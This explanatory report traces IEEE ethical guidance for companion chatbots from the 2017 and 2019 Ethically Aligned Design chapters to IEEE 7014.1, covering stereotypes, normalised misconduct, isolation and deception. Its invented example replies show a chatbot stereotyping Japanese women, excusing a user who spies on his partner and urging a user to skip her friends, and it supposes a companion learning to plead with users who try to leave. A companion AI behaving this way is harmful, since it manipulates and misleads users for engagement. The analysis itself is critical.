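# Ethical guidance for companion chatbots on stereotypes, unethical norms and offline relationships

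## Companion chatbots and the three concerns about them

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Several companies build apps solely for this purpose, and well-known examples include Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets users design a character and choose whether it is a friend or a lover. People also form such relationships with general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

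Standards bodies, which publish agreed technical or ethical documents through a set procedure, have tried to set out what companion chatbots should not do to their users. The most involved is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published its latest document on the subject, IEEE 7014.1, in June 2026. The guidance addresses three concerns: that a companion may reinforce harmful stereotypes of a group, that it may make unethical conduct seem normal, and that it may isolate users or replace their offline relationships.

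Whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends on how a person uses it, and the maker's label is a poor guide to that. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom had spent more than three hours a week with the system for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some treated Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Because participants came partly from online fan groups for each product, the study shows that the uses overlap but not how often. People can become deeply attached to a general assistant. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for a time.

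### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely, mostly because surveys ask about different things. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a Pew Research Center report based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users had significant social or emotional interactions with general assistants. That group includes people who ask for advice on important life issues or rehearse a romantic situation. Only a third of the group, or about 9% of adult internet users, thought of the AI as a friend, which is much closer to Pew's figures.

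The same problem affects the figures for teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. The widely repeated figure that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). In that survey, only a third used companions for social interaction or relationships, and 46% saw them mainly as tools or programs. The figure was also a third in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A reasonable reading is that a sizeable minority of young people use AI for company at least sometimes, and that far fewer adults would describe their own use that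 way.

General assistants have many more users than the dedicated apps. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 78% of teenagers in Britain who used AI companions said they used ChatGPT. Guidance that covered only apps sold as companions would therefore miss most of the use. IEEE 7014.1 extends to general-purpose products marketed as companions, assistants, co-pilots or agents (IEEE, 2026).

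### What makes a chatbot a companion

A companion chatbot usually has a persona, which is a character with a name, a personality and often a gender, race or age. Replika's users choose an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, and can have several characters at once. Users of a general assistant can get a similar result by describing the character they want. The choice of persona matters for the concern about stereotypes because a chatbot playing a character of a particular race or gender may portray that group in a stereotyped way.

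Memory turns separate conversations into something like a shared history. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) describes how Replika draws on earlier exchanges, adapts to the user's preferences and offers praise, encouragement and affirmation. Such praise can become what AI researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they would like to hear. The users Manoli and colleagues studied valued the ways a chatbot differs from a person, including its constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". A human friend who hears the same grievance repeatedly may get bored or point out that the user is in the wrong. A companion chatbot that never does either is pleasant to talk to but does little to discourage bad behaviour.

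Constant availability also removes the usual limits on a relationship. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) summarises work by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Sony AI and elsewhere, who list the lack of a natural endpoint among the harmful traits of these systems. People move away, grow apart or die, but a companion chatbot can go on indefinitely unless the company discontinues it. If that happens, users may grieve as they would for a person.

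The company's decision is commercial, as are many design decisions. Subscriptions bring in money only while users keep paying, and advertising brings in more the longer users stay. This does not mean that every developer sets out to make users dependent. But much of the guidance recommends changes that may reduce a developer's revenue, such as making a companion less flattering or having it encourage users to log off and see their friends.

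### Weak, strong and emulated empathy

The IEEE working group's 2026 document bases its approach on Bakir and McStay's distinction between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing, reading, profiling or judging a person's state and behaviour, and interacting with them accordingly. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling, solidarity, co-presence (the sense of being there with someone) and responsibility towards the other person. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened and adjusts her tone shows weak empathy. She shows strong empathy if she also feels for the patient and thinks it is up to her to help.

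Emulated empathy is the use of AI to produce the appearance of strong empathy by weak means. Bakir and McStay's fuller definitions usefully distinguish it from weak empathy, although their executive summary uses "emulated" and "weak" as synonyms. Software that detects frustration in a caller's voice and passes the call to a senior colleague has weak empathy but does not give the appearance of strong empathy. A companion that responds to bad news with "I'm so sorry, I've been worried about you all day" displays a feeling and a concern that, on this account, do not exist. Marketing can strengthen the impression. McStay notes that Replika's advertising has called it "the AI friend to fall in love with" and that Nomi's has promised "a soul".

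McStay, who chaired the working group and so has a stake in its vocabulary, thinks the central harm is the blurring of strong and weak empathy. In his British survey of 1,009 teenage users, 77% knew that AI cannot feel, but 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think. Correcting such beliefs may not be enough. Bakir and McStay, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, point out that people perceive human-like qualities largely involuntarily, so someone who knows what a chatbot is may still not treat it as just another piece of media. If so, users could give a companion's remarks about other people, about right and wrong, or about how to spend an evening some of the weight they would give a friend's opinion. The three concerns are about these kinds of remarks.

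### Stereotypes, unethical norms and offline relationships

Some invented exchanges show how the three concerns differ. Suppose a man sets up a girlfriend persona, describes her as Japanese, and asks what she would like to do at the weekend. The chatbot replies in character that she will be happy with whatever he decides, because Japanese women are brought up to please. He had not asked for the stereotype. A stereotype clause is guidance against such replies. It concerns what the system says, so a stranger could find the fault in the text without knowing anything about the man.

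Suppose a user admits to reading his partner's messages while she sleeps. His companion chatbot replies that anyone who has been hurt before would do the same, and that it only shows how much he cares. Although the reply stereotypes no group, it is worrying because the user may come to think spying on a partner is acceptable and keep doing it. A norms clause, which says that a companion should not make unethical conduct seem normal or acceptable, is therefore partly about what the user comes to believe. The same reply might persuade one user and strike another as so obviously wrong that he stops spying.

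In a third case, a woman writes that she is tired and may skip a friend's birthday dinner. Her companion replies that a quiet evening together sounds lovely, and that it will always be there when other people wear her out. One such message is nearly harmless, but repeated every Friday for a year, it might leave her with fewer friends. A displacement clause, which is guidance against isolating users or replacing their human relationships, concerns changes in a user's life that no single conversation can establish. Displacement could occur even if every reply were unobjectionable, because time spent with a companion is no longer available for other people.

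These claims need different kinds of evidence. To look for stereotypes, a researcher can give a system many personas that differ only in race or gender and compare the output. This test needs no users, but it cannot measure effects on what people believe, which the word "reinforce", often used in such guidance, also implies. For the clause on norms, transcripts can show that a companion approved of something bad. To find out whether its approval changed anybody's standards, researchers have to compare users' judgements before and after, or compare users with similar people who did not use the system.

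Displacement is even harder to establish because cause and effect can run in either direction. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others did. Gault quotes the researchers as cautioning that they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. Finding out requires studies that follow the same people over time, or experiments that assign some people to use a companion.

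### Standards, recommended practices and laws

Anyone who wants to turn these concerns into guidance has to decide how binding it should be. The IEEE develops standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), where volunteers draft a document in a working group and then put it to a ballot. The procedures of one of its committees (IEEE, 2025) give any interested person the right to state a position and have it considered, and give those whose direct and material interests would suffer the right to appeal. They also call for a balance of interests so that no single group dominates. A document gets its standing from this process, not from the IEEE's name on the cover. Bakir and McStay's paper, for example, appeared under the IEEE SA's imprint with a notice that it was not an IEEE standard.

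IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, although its supporters often call it a standard. In the loose sense, "standard" covers every document that the IEEE's standards process produces. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sorts these documents by their force. A standard in the strict sense contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice presents the procedures and positions that the IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice without making a clear-cut recommendation.

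The difference lies in a few verbs that the manual defines exactly. "Shall" marks a requirement from which no deviation is permitted. "Should" marks a course of action as preferred or particularly suitable, but not necessarily required. "May" gives permission. For example, if a standard states that a companion *shall* remind users every hour that they are talking to software, a product without the reminder does not conform. If a recommended practice states that it *should*, the reminder is good practice, but the developer can decide against it. If the verb is *may*, the reminder is allowed.

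Even the word "shall" in an IEEE standard creates no legal duty. IEEE SA defines it as what a product must do "in order to conform to the standard", so a company that never claims to conform breaks no promise or law by ignoring it. A statute applies to everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or regulator can enforce it. New York law, for example, requires companion systems to remind users repeatedly that they are communicating with a program that cannot feel human emotion. IEEE 7014.1 recommends a very similar reminder for long sessions, but of the two, only the New York law can expose a developer to legal action for leaving it out.

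Soft law is guidance that is not binding by itself but may shape conduct, contracts, regulation or court rulings. A regulator can refer to it in a code of practice, or a public body can make compliance a condition of purchase. The Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* also suggests that courts could treat IEEE 7014.1 as evidence of reasonable design. The lab supported the standard's drafting and is promoting it, so this is a hope rather than a record of what courts have done. McStay concedes that a standard has little effect until regulators back it with enforcement.

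Whichever route it takes, someone has to be able to check whether a product complies with the standard. This check is called conformity assessment, and either the product's maker or an outside party can do it. IEEE SA allows its documents to set technical criteria for these checks. Where health, safety or environmental protection is at stake, they may also call for an independent assessor, but they may never prescribe a particular firm. A clause worded with "should" gives the assessor less to check, because a developer can depart from a recommendation and still conform. The subject of the clause also matters, because an assessor could test a companion's replies for stereotypes before the product goes on sale, but evidence that it had left its users with fewer friendships would exist only after people had used it for months.

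## The IEEE's 2017 and 2019 guidelines on intimate systems

The IEEE published guidance on all three concerns in December 2017, more than eight years before IEEE 7014.1. The guidance appeared in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which covers the ethics of what the IEEE calls autonomous and intelligent systems. One chapter, IEEE's *Affective Computing* (2017), deals with machines that detect, imitate or influence emotion. Its section "When Systems Become Intimate" lists what such machines should not do to people who form close relationships with them. The first full edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), revises the list under the title "When Systems Care" and omits the clause on norms.

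Both chapters take most of their examples from robots, mainly sex robots in 2017 and care robots in 2019, although Replika launched in the same year as version 2. But their recommendations apply to "intimate systems" and "affective systems" in general, so they also cover a chatbot without a body.

### Who wrote the texts and what standing they have

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a volunteer programme of IEEE SA, produced both versions and assigned each subject to a separate committee. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, chaired the Affective Computing Committee in 2017. By 2019 the philosopher John Sullins had replaced Arkin as Bryson's co-chair. The members that year included Rosalind Picard and Cynthia Breazeal of the Massachusetts Institute of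 Technology, both of whom had founded companies that make emotional or social technology.

The initiative published a first version in December 2016 and received more than 200 pages of comments. Many readers found it "fairly 'Western'". The initiative accepted this criticism in IEEE's *Executive Summary* (2017), since most of its 100 original members came from North America and the European Union. It recruited people from China, Iran, Brazil and several other countries, and had about 250 members when version 2 appeared.

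Version 2 drew another 300 pages of comments, which the initiative published as received in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. Of roughly 70 submissions, 16 came from groups at the University of Virginia, most of them engineering students. McStay, who later chaired the IEEE 7014.1 working group, also sent comments asking the IEEE to find a way to hear from ordinary citizens.

Some comments seem to have changed the chapter. McStay wanted a rule against collecting data about people's emotions without their opt-in consent, and the 2019 chapter has a very similar recommendation on data about emotional reactions to nudges (subtle attempts to influence behaviour). He also argued that amplifying or dampening emotion was not the main danger, because players enjoy having their emotions amplified in games, but the committee kept its warning about both.

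Version 2 contains only "candidate recommendations", and according to the IEEE summary, committee members may not have agreed on all of them. It also carries notices that it is not an IEEE standard and that its recommendations are the opinions of committee members, not an IEEE position. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, took this to mean that the document was unofficial. IEEE SA explained in a note to the published IEEE comments that *Ethically Aligned Design* was an official document, because an approved programme had produced it, but was not an approved position statement of the IEEE as a whole.

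The 2019 edition has somewhat more weight. It drops the word "candidate", and IEEE SA's Board of Governors endorsed it and offered it to businesses, governments and the public for consideration. It still carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the IEEE's position. In 2017 the initiative had planned for its committees to vote on every candidate recommendation. The IEEE's account of how the 2019 edition was produced describes vetting but mentions no votes on individual items, so readers cannot tell how much support any one clause had.

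### The two lists compared

| Subject | IEEE, 2017 | IEEE, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and inequality | Systems must not contribute to sexism, negative body-image stereotypes, or gender or racial inequality | Systems must not contribute to stereotypes, gender or racial inequality, or "the exacerbation of human misery" |
| Manipulation | Systems must avoid sexual or psychological manipulation unless the user knows about it and opts in | Designers must not make systems "explicitly engage in" psychological manipulation unless the user knows and consents |
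| Isolation | Systems should not contribute to users' isolation from other human companions | Systems should avoid contributing to users' isolation from society |
| Human partners | Designers must foresee and publicly acknowledge that systems can come between partners and cause jealousy or disgust | Designers must publicly acknowledge this risk, for example in a notice with the product |
| Unethical norms | Systems must not foster deviant or criminal behaviour, and sex robots should not normalise taboo, unethical or illegal sexual practices | No such item |
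| Personhood | Companies should not market AI as a person, and should make clear that people designed and built it | The same, for caring applications |
| Law | No such item in this list | Lawmakers need to reconsider laws on personal imagery, and systems need to conform with local laws and mores |

The stereotype clause became broader and less specific between 2017 and 2019. Only the 2019 wording covers stereotypes about age, such as a companion that plays an old man as helpless and confused. Dropping the word "sexism" made little difference, because gender inequality stayed in the list. Dropping body image matters more, because an avatar's appearance is one of the easier things for an assessor to examine. The new phrase about human misery adds almost nothing that anyone could test.

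On isolation, the 2017 wording is closer to what a displacement clause needs. After a year, the woman whose companion encourages her to stay in every Friday may have lost most of her friends while still going to work, visiting her parents and chatting to her neighbours. She would then be isolated from human companions but hardly from society. The 2019 chapter partly makes up for this with a new recommendation that affective systems should support "meaningful relationships", but a developer of companions could easily miss it because it appears under a question about AI replacing people within organisations. Neither version suggests how to measure isolation or how much of it would be too much.

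The 2019 guidelines narrowed the manipulation clause by adding the word "explicitly". Suppose a developer trains a companion to keep conversations going as long as possible, and the system learns to plead with users who try to leave, though nobody designed it to. The 2017 wording covers this case, but the 2019 wording arguably does not. James Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, had raised almost the same problem in his comments on the chapter's section about nudging. He pointed out that a system may influence or even addict its users, to the company's benefit, without anyone intending it, and he proposed a sentence saying so, which the committee did not add.

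The clause on human partners improved in one respect, because an assessor can check whether a product comes with a notice about possible effects on a user's relationships much more easily than whether its designer foresaw jealousy.

### Why the norms clause disappeared

In 2017 the norms clause had two sentences. The first said that intimate systems "must not foster deviant or criminal behavior". The second said that sex robots in particular should not normalise practices such as paedophilia and rape. The IEEE chapter separately discussed whether governments should ban sex robots. The committee reported arguments that the robots could reduce human trafficking and sexually transmitted infections, but thought they would probably make the sex industry seem more normal, increase the tendency to objectify women and disrupt relationships between people. It recommended regulation, "not a ban, in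 accordance with cultural norms". It also suggested that the law should allow supervised therapeutic use if studies proved that this reduced reoffending by sex offenders.

The 2019 chapter omits the whole discussion. An endnote places intimate robots "for therapeutic and personal use" outside the edition's scope and refers readers to Sullins's 2012 paper "Robots, Love, and Sex". The committee also cut the word "sexual" from the clause on manipulation. The norms clause therefore most likely disappeared because the committee, or its reviewers, removed sex robots from the document. Lack of interest is an unlikely reason, since the new co-chair had written on the subject himself.

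This explanation fits the second sentence of the clause better than the first, which was not specifically about sex robots and could have stayed. The IEEE chapter gives no reason for dropping the clause. McStay and Isaak both commented on the 2017 chapter, but neither mentioned the clause. The reviewers of the 2019 edition considered how mature each chapter was, whether it fitted IEEE policy statements, and whether the IEEE would remain neutral in areas where it might later become active. A clause on sexual morality could have failed any of these tests, though nothing in the edition shows that it did. Doubts about the evidence are a weaker explanation, because the committee kept the clause on isolation, for which it had no better evidence.

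The clause was in any case poorly worded, because "taboo", "unethical" and "illegal" describe different things. Many people regard some sexual practices between consenting adults as taboo without thinking them wrong, and several countries make gay sex a crime. A developer who followed the clause literally in one of those countries could not offer a gay man a boyfriend persona. The two examples, paedophilia and rape, both involve a lack of valid consent. A clause based on consent would have avoided the difficulty, but it would still have covered only sex. The man who reads his partner's messages while she sleeps would have to come under "deviant or criminal behavior", which is too vague to help an assessor much.

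The 2019 chapter still raised the concern about norms in its part on culture. The committee warned that interacting with machines could affect the norms of individuals and societies, and called for research to measure changes in "habits, norms, and principles". The 2017 limit on design thus became a topic for research, and it returned as design guidance only with IEEE 7014.1 in 2026.

### From "could alter" to "presently unknown"

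The other notable change, in the same part of the chapter, concerns long-term use of affective systems without cultural sensitivity. In 2017 the committee stated that such use "could alter" how people interact in society. In 2019 it wrote that it was "presently unknown" whether such use could do so.

The reasoning stayed much the same between 2017 and 2019. People pick up norms partly by mirroring those around them, and some machine learning systems improve by mirroring people. Each can therefore influence the other, and someone who talks to a machine every day may adopt some of its habits. The 2017 chapter gave the example of children who, through a machine, learn values that differ from their community's. The committee dropped the example in 2019, but added that the power of these systems to influence culture at scale was "an area of substantial concern".

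"Presently unknown" was more accurate, because neither version offers a measurement of such a change and "could" expressed only a possibility. Experts also disagreed about the risk. The reading lists in both versions include "Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage", a commentary by Bryson, the committee's co-chair.

The recommendations became stricter even though the claim became more cautious. In 2017 the committee wanted parents, nurse practitioners, social workers and governments to learn to detect AI's influence on people. In 2019 it gave this task to whoever puts the system into people's lives, which for a companion chatbot would usually be the company that runs it. The 2017 chapter reserved shutting down harmful systems for "the most extreme case", but the 2019 chapter has no such qualification. Stricter recommendations are compatible with a more cautious claim,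 because if nobody knows what long-term use does to people, the company that profits from it is a sensible choice to monitor the effects. It has the usage records and can change the product.

In 2017 the committee limited this concern to systems that lack cultural sensitivity, which is odd given the reasoning about mirroring. In 2019 it kept that limit in the heading, but added in the explanation that systems with "enhanced" or "different" cultural sensitivity could also alter how people respond to social and cultural cues. A companion that knows a user's culture well and reflects it back may strengthen his norms even if it doesn't change them, which could be good or bad depending on the norms.

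### Adapting to a community that demeans women

In its 2017 chapter, the IEEE committee recommended that affective systems detect differences between their values and those of the people they interact with, and "alter their interactions accordingly". As a society's values change, systems should adapt their own ethical values to match. The committee thought that systems needed to respect local values whether or not any ethical principles are universal. Yet its list for intimate systems prohibits any contribution to sexism or to gender or racial inequality.

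The 2019 chapter has the same conflict in a milder form. It says systems should adapt "where appropriate" to their users' "norms", a word that replaced "ethical values" in several places. The committee acknowledged that how systems should reflect the values of designers or users was "not a settled discussion". But it also added conformity with local mores to the list that prohibits contributing to inequality, so the same list now contains both conflicting demands.

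Suppose a man lives in a community where most people believe that a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job. His wife has accepted one without asking, and he asks his companion chatbot whether he should make her give it up. Saying yes would reflect his values and those of his community but contribute to inequality in his home, while saying that the decision is hers would mean not adapting to those values.

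Systems "must not" contribute to inequality, but they only "should" adapt, or adapt "where appropriate", so a reader could conclude that the prohibition takes priority. However, the chapter doesn't define these verbs or give an order of priority, and a developer who accepted this ranking would still need to know how far the prohibition extends.

#### A human-rights floor

In its comments on version 2, ARTICLE 19 proposed human rights as a firmer basis, a minimum that every system must meet ("the floor, and not the ceiling"). Isaak similarly wanted systems that influence behaviour for the good of society to do so consistently with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He observed that people have used ideas of social benefit to justify anything from individual liberty to ethnic cleansing.

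Under a minimum standard of human rights, a companion should not advise the man to make his wife resign, because the Universal Declaration gives spouses equal rights during marriage and gives everyone free choice of employment. This standard also partly answers the complaint that engineers in rich countries are imposing their own values, because governments from many parts of the world have accepted these rights. Both versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* already list human rights as their first general principle. The 2017 IEEE summary states only that systems should not infringe them, while the 2019 edition requires people to create and operate systems to "respect, promote, and protect" them.

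Local law can conflict with the minimum standard. ARTICLE 19 criticised the initiative's law committee for asking systems to comply with all international and domestic law without recognising that the two can clash. The 2019 call to conform with "local laws and mores" might seem to require a companion to support local law, but in a country whose law required a husband's permission, it could not do so and also meet the minimum standard. A developer would have to avoid the subject, accept the legal risk or stay out of the market.

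Another problem is that human rights set a low minimum standard. If the man remarks that women are hopeless with money and his companion agrees, it reinforces a stereotype, but it would be a stretch to say that it violates anyone's rights. The United Nations' 1979 convention on discrimination against women commits governments to work against stereotyped roles for the sexes, but it doesn't put that duty on developers or give them a test for a chatbot's replies.

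#### Adapting manners but not values

A second solution is to let the companion adapt how it speaks while keeping fixed limits on what it endorses. Much of the committee's material supports this. Its practical advice on culture concerns small talk, personal space, eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. Even where the 2017 chapter discusses clashes of values, its examples are misunderstood gestures and inappropriate eye contact. The 2019 IEEE chapter replaces "conflict" with "misunderstanding" as the thing to avoid. The committee may have mostly meant manners, although both versions use the word "values".

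In the example, the companion could address the man as formally as he expects, acknowledge that he feels slighted, and disagree indirectly if bluntness would be rude. It could do all this without agreeing that his wife needed permission.

Manners can express values. In a community with a low view of women, good manners for a woman may include deferring to men, apologising often and never contradicting them. A wife persona that follows these rules is polite by local standards but demeaning in every conversation. One way to tell courtesy from inequality is to check whether a husband persona shows the same deference to a female user. If it does, the deference is probably ordinary courtesy. If only female personas defer, the etiquette expresses the inequality that the committee prohibited.

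#### Leaving the choice to users or to the community

Emil Vlad, an engineer who commented on version 2, wanted developers to make systems as ethically neutral and configurable as possible, so that users could load the values they preferred. He thought responsibility would then rest largely with the user, as it does with someone who uses a knife. This would stop developers from imposing their values on everyone. But the man in the example would choose settings that agree with him, and his wife would bear the consequences without having any say in the settings. The comparison with a knife is also weak, because a chatbot can reassure its user that he is right.

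A developer who relies on the community's values has to decide whose values those are. In a comment on another chapter of version 2, five of the University of Virginia students objected that no community has a single identity and that one person may belong to two communities with different norms. They also pointed out that laws can conflict with a community's morals, citing the laws that once upheld slavery. Their point applies to the man's marriage, because his wife and other women who want to work also belong to the community, and a survey of local opinion could record the majority's view but miss their disagreement. A developer who adapts to "the community" may in practice side with its most powerful members.

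Protecting a minimum set of rights while letting manners vary by culture would deal with the case of the wife's job, but not with the remark about women and money. To deal with that remark, the guidance would have to give the stereotype clause priority over adaptation to local values, and neither the 2017 nor the 2019 version does.

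## IEEE 7014.1: how it was written and what it recommends

In 2019, the IEEE published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* and authorised a project to write a formal standard on machines that imitate empathy. That project led to IEEE 7014 in 2024 and then to IEEE 7014.1, which extends that standard to companions and other general-purpose assistants. Unlike the 2017 and 2019 chapters, both documents went through the IEEE's full procedure of drafting, balloting and board approval.

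### The parent standard, IEEE 7014

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) contains guidance on how to develop, deploy and retire systems that attempt to emulate aspects of human empathy. Ben Bland chaired the working group, whose stated purpose on its IEEE page is to promote human flourishing and protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation". The work ran from June 2019 to May 2024. Bakir and McStay describe the standard as mainly about single-purpose biometric systems, such as software that labels facial expressions. The group had done much of its work before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made fluent conversation with a machine common.

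At the end of 2020 the group had 28 voting members and 85 interested participants. Some members thought that universal ethical answers existed and that the group could find them by stating the problems more clearly. Others thought that ethics depends on local and social context. *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), an article by members of the group in Technology and Society, reports that they had not reconciled these views.

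They did agree that they should not prescribe one set of ethics as correct everywhere. But they also worried that guidance too open to interpretation would have no force, or would help companies with "ethical whitewashing". They compromised by combining normative guidance with tools that developers use to assess their own products. Self-assessment is cheap and leaves room for cultural differences, but companies can also use the tools to whitewash their products.

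### From authorisation to publication

An IEEE project starts with a project authorisation request, a form that sets out the planned document's title, scope and purpose. The IEEE approved the request for P7014.1 (the "P" marks an unfinished project) on 21 March 2024, two months before it approved the parent standard. According to Bakir and McStay, the mass release of large language models from 2022 prompted the project. McStay became chair, with Bland as vice chair and Karen Bennet as secretary. All three had worked on the parent standard.

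The scope on the working group's IEEE page covers general-purpose products marketed as "empathic partners, personal AI, co-pilots, assistants" or with "related phrasing". The final scope, in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), adds companions and agents to the list. "Related phrasing" arguably covered companions already, but a company selling an AI girlfriend could have disputed that.

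By August 2024 the group had met only three or four times, but McStay said in an IEEE interview that the draft was already "quite advanced". The officers and their collaborators had presumably written much of it before most members joined. If so, later members were mostly amending a text that others had shaped.

On 12 February 2026, the board approved the second draft, dated July 2025. A reseller lists unapproved and approved versions of the IEEE draft under the same number and date, which suggests that the wording changed little in those seven months. If so, the group finished its text just before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and before the first weeks of 2026, when the Emotional AI Lab says American states introduced dozens of chatbot bills.

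The IEEE published the final 55-page document on 12 June 2026, and it is free to read. The lab says the work took 18 months, while McStay says roughly two years. They are probably counting to different points, since the draft came 16 months after authorisation, in July 2025, and board approval came at almost 23 months.

### Who could take part and who voted

Anyone could join the working group. According to its page, people could contact an officer, register an interest in the IEEE's online system or subscribe to a public mailing list, and those who could not attend calls could contribute in other ways. McStay encouraged people who thought they knew too little to take part. One member had worried about not understanding how language models work, but was an expert on misinformation and a leading authority on deception.

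The working group writes the draft, and a separate ballot group then votes on whether to approve it. Joining the working group does not give someone a vote in that ballot. Voters normally have to be members of IEEE SA or pay a fee.

The IEEE uses "consensus" to mean a large majority. IEEE SA's ballot rules have long required at least 75% of the ballot group to return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no to vote yes. A document can therefore pass with the approval of about 56% of the group, or less if some members abstain. Voters can object to particular passages, but they approve or reject the document as a whole. As with the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, readers cannot tell how much support any one recommendation had. The IEEE's project record gives the approval date but no vote figures.

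The Emotional AI Lab says the working group had about 70 people from many countries and disciplines. McStay writes that they came from every continent, though in 2024 he said that the group reached much of the world but not with "equal density", which he blamed on time zones. The group met online for 90 minutes at 14:00 UTC on the fourth Wednesday of each month, which is the afternoon in Britain, 6 or 7 a.m. in California, 11 p.m. in Tokyo and midnight or later in Sydney. McStay wanted the IEEE to let members work and vote in their own time, as some governments and large companies do.

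British academics played a large part. The Emotional AI Lab ran a project called AEGIS, funded by the Responsible AI UK programme, to assemble the working group and develop the standard. Emotional AI Lab's *GPAI standards* lists AEGIS's five leaders as McStay and Vian Bakir of Bangor University, Alex Laffer of the University of Winchester, Phoebe Li of the University of Sussex, and Bland. The project's partners were the IEEE, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the Indonesian campus of Monash University.

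Companies' role is less clear. McStay gave talks on technical standards at Microsoft in Cambridge and to Infosys in Bengaluru, but these don't show that either company's engineers were in the working group. The lab doesn't break down the members by employer or country. It also doesn't mention consulting people who use companions, although McStay had once urged the IEEE to find a way to hear from ordinary citizens. His survey of British teenagers provides evidence about users, but it didn't give them a say in the wording.

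Openness about membership matters because members of the parent group disagreed. They wrote in 2021 that they needed, "as an absolute minimum", to be transparent about their make-up, so that others could judge which norms were likely to inform their views. Readers can judge little about those norms from a total of 70 people and a list of continents. A group mainly of academics who study emotion and technology would probably see more danger in a warm-sounding chatbot than a group of its satisfied users would.

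### The Tokyo workshops on cultural difference

In June 2024, soon after the work began, members of the project held two workshops in Tokyo to gather Japanese and regional views on emulated empathy. McStay, Frederic Andres of the National Institute of Informatics and four colleagues reported the results that August in a white paper, *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering*. The paper recommends distinguishing strong from weak empathy in AI partners. It also recommends that people examine their own ethical assumptions about technology and be prepared to criticise them.

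Japan was a useful place to question a draft that came largely from Britain. Bakir and McStay suggest that someone with a Shinto background may be more open than a European ethicist to the idea that an object can be partly a subject. A rule that a companion must never seem alive might therefore look less obvious in Japan than in Britain. Attitudes to lying may also vary. Bakir and McStay cite research by Nishimura in which Japanese participants were fairly lenient about being lied to, while New Zealanders were mostly angry or resentful. They add that studies comparing collectivist and individualist cultures have given inconsistent results, so a developer would have little basis for setting a companion's honesty by country.

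The advice about assumptions is for people who write standards, and it does not help with the man who asks his companion chatbot whether to make his wife give up her job. The AEGIS project's stated aim, for the standard to complement international human rights and regional law, is more relevant to his question. That aim is close to the minimum standard of human rights that ARTICLE 19 proposed for *Ethically Aligned Design*, and it has the same limits.

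### When a companion may deceive its user

The group also discussed deception publicly. Bakir, Bennet and colleagues (2024) presented *When is Deception OK?* at an IEEE conference in Mexico, describing the question as one without an easy answer. Bakir and McStay's white paper followed three months later and discusses deception in more detail.

The white paper defines deception as misleading others into believing something that the deceiver does not believe. This definition fits a chatbot badly because, according to the paper, a chatbot has no inner life. Some of the scholars it discusses therefore look instead at what the developer intended. Others, including Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, hold that a person who comes to think a robot loves them has been deceived even if nobody intended it. The second view has wider consequences for companion chatbots, because a language model picks up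 warm phrases from human writing whether or not its developer wants them.

Bakir and McStay accept some deception, using consent as their rule of thumb, as with a theatre audience that knows the actors are pretending. They allow deception that makes a system easier to use in a way that serves the user, such as a voice assistant saying "uh-huh", and deception that entertains people who know about it. A woman who creates a vampire boyfriend for fun has consented to the fiction. It would be different if the chatbot used her affection to get her to buy a more expensive subscription.

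They also expect more of a companion, and of the company that supplies it, as it becomes important in its user's life and the user comes to rely on its loyalty. A shop assistant only needs to work out what a customer wants, but people expect a friend to be on their side. Bakir and McStay describe this higher standard as a fiduciary responsibility, a duty like a trustee's to act in another person's interests.

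The draft recommendation on honesty says that a system should give accurate information about itself, reveal what it is when asked, and not feign mental states or produce first-person reports of subjective experience. Taken literally, this would prohibit "I missed you" and most of what a romantic companion says. But the recommendation then allows developers to balance honesty against the user's enjoyment, based on whether the deception has real-world consequences and whether there is "any risk of confusion" about what the partner is.

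This test is harder to pass than it looks, because some of the teenagers in McStay's British survey believed that AI can feel and so are at real risk of confusion. A developer could reasonably conclude that a companion may say "I missed you" to an adult who has read a clear explanation, but not to a 14-year-old. The white paper doesn't state this explicitly, though it recommends particular care with children.

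### What the 29 recommendations cover

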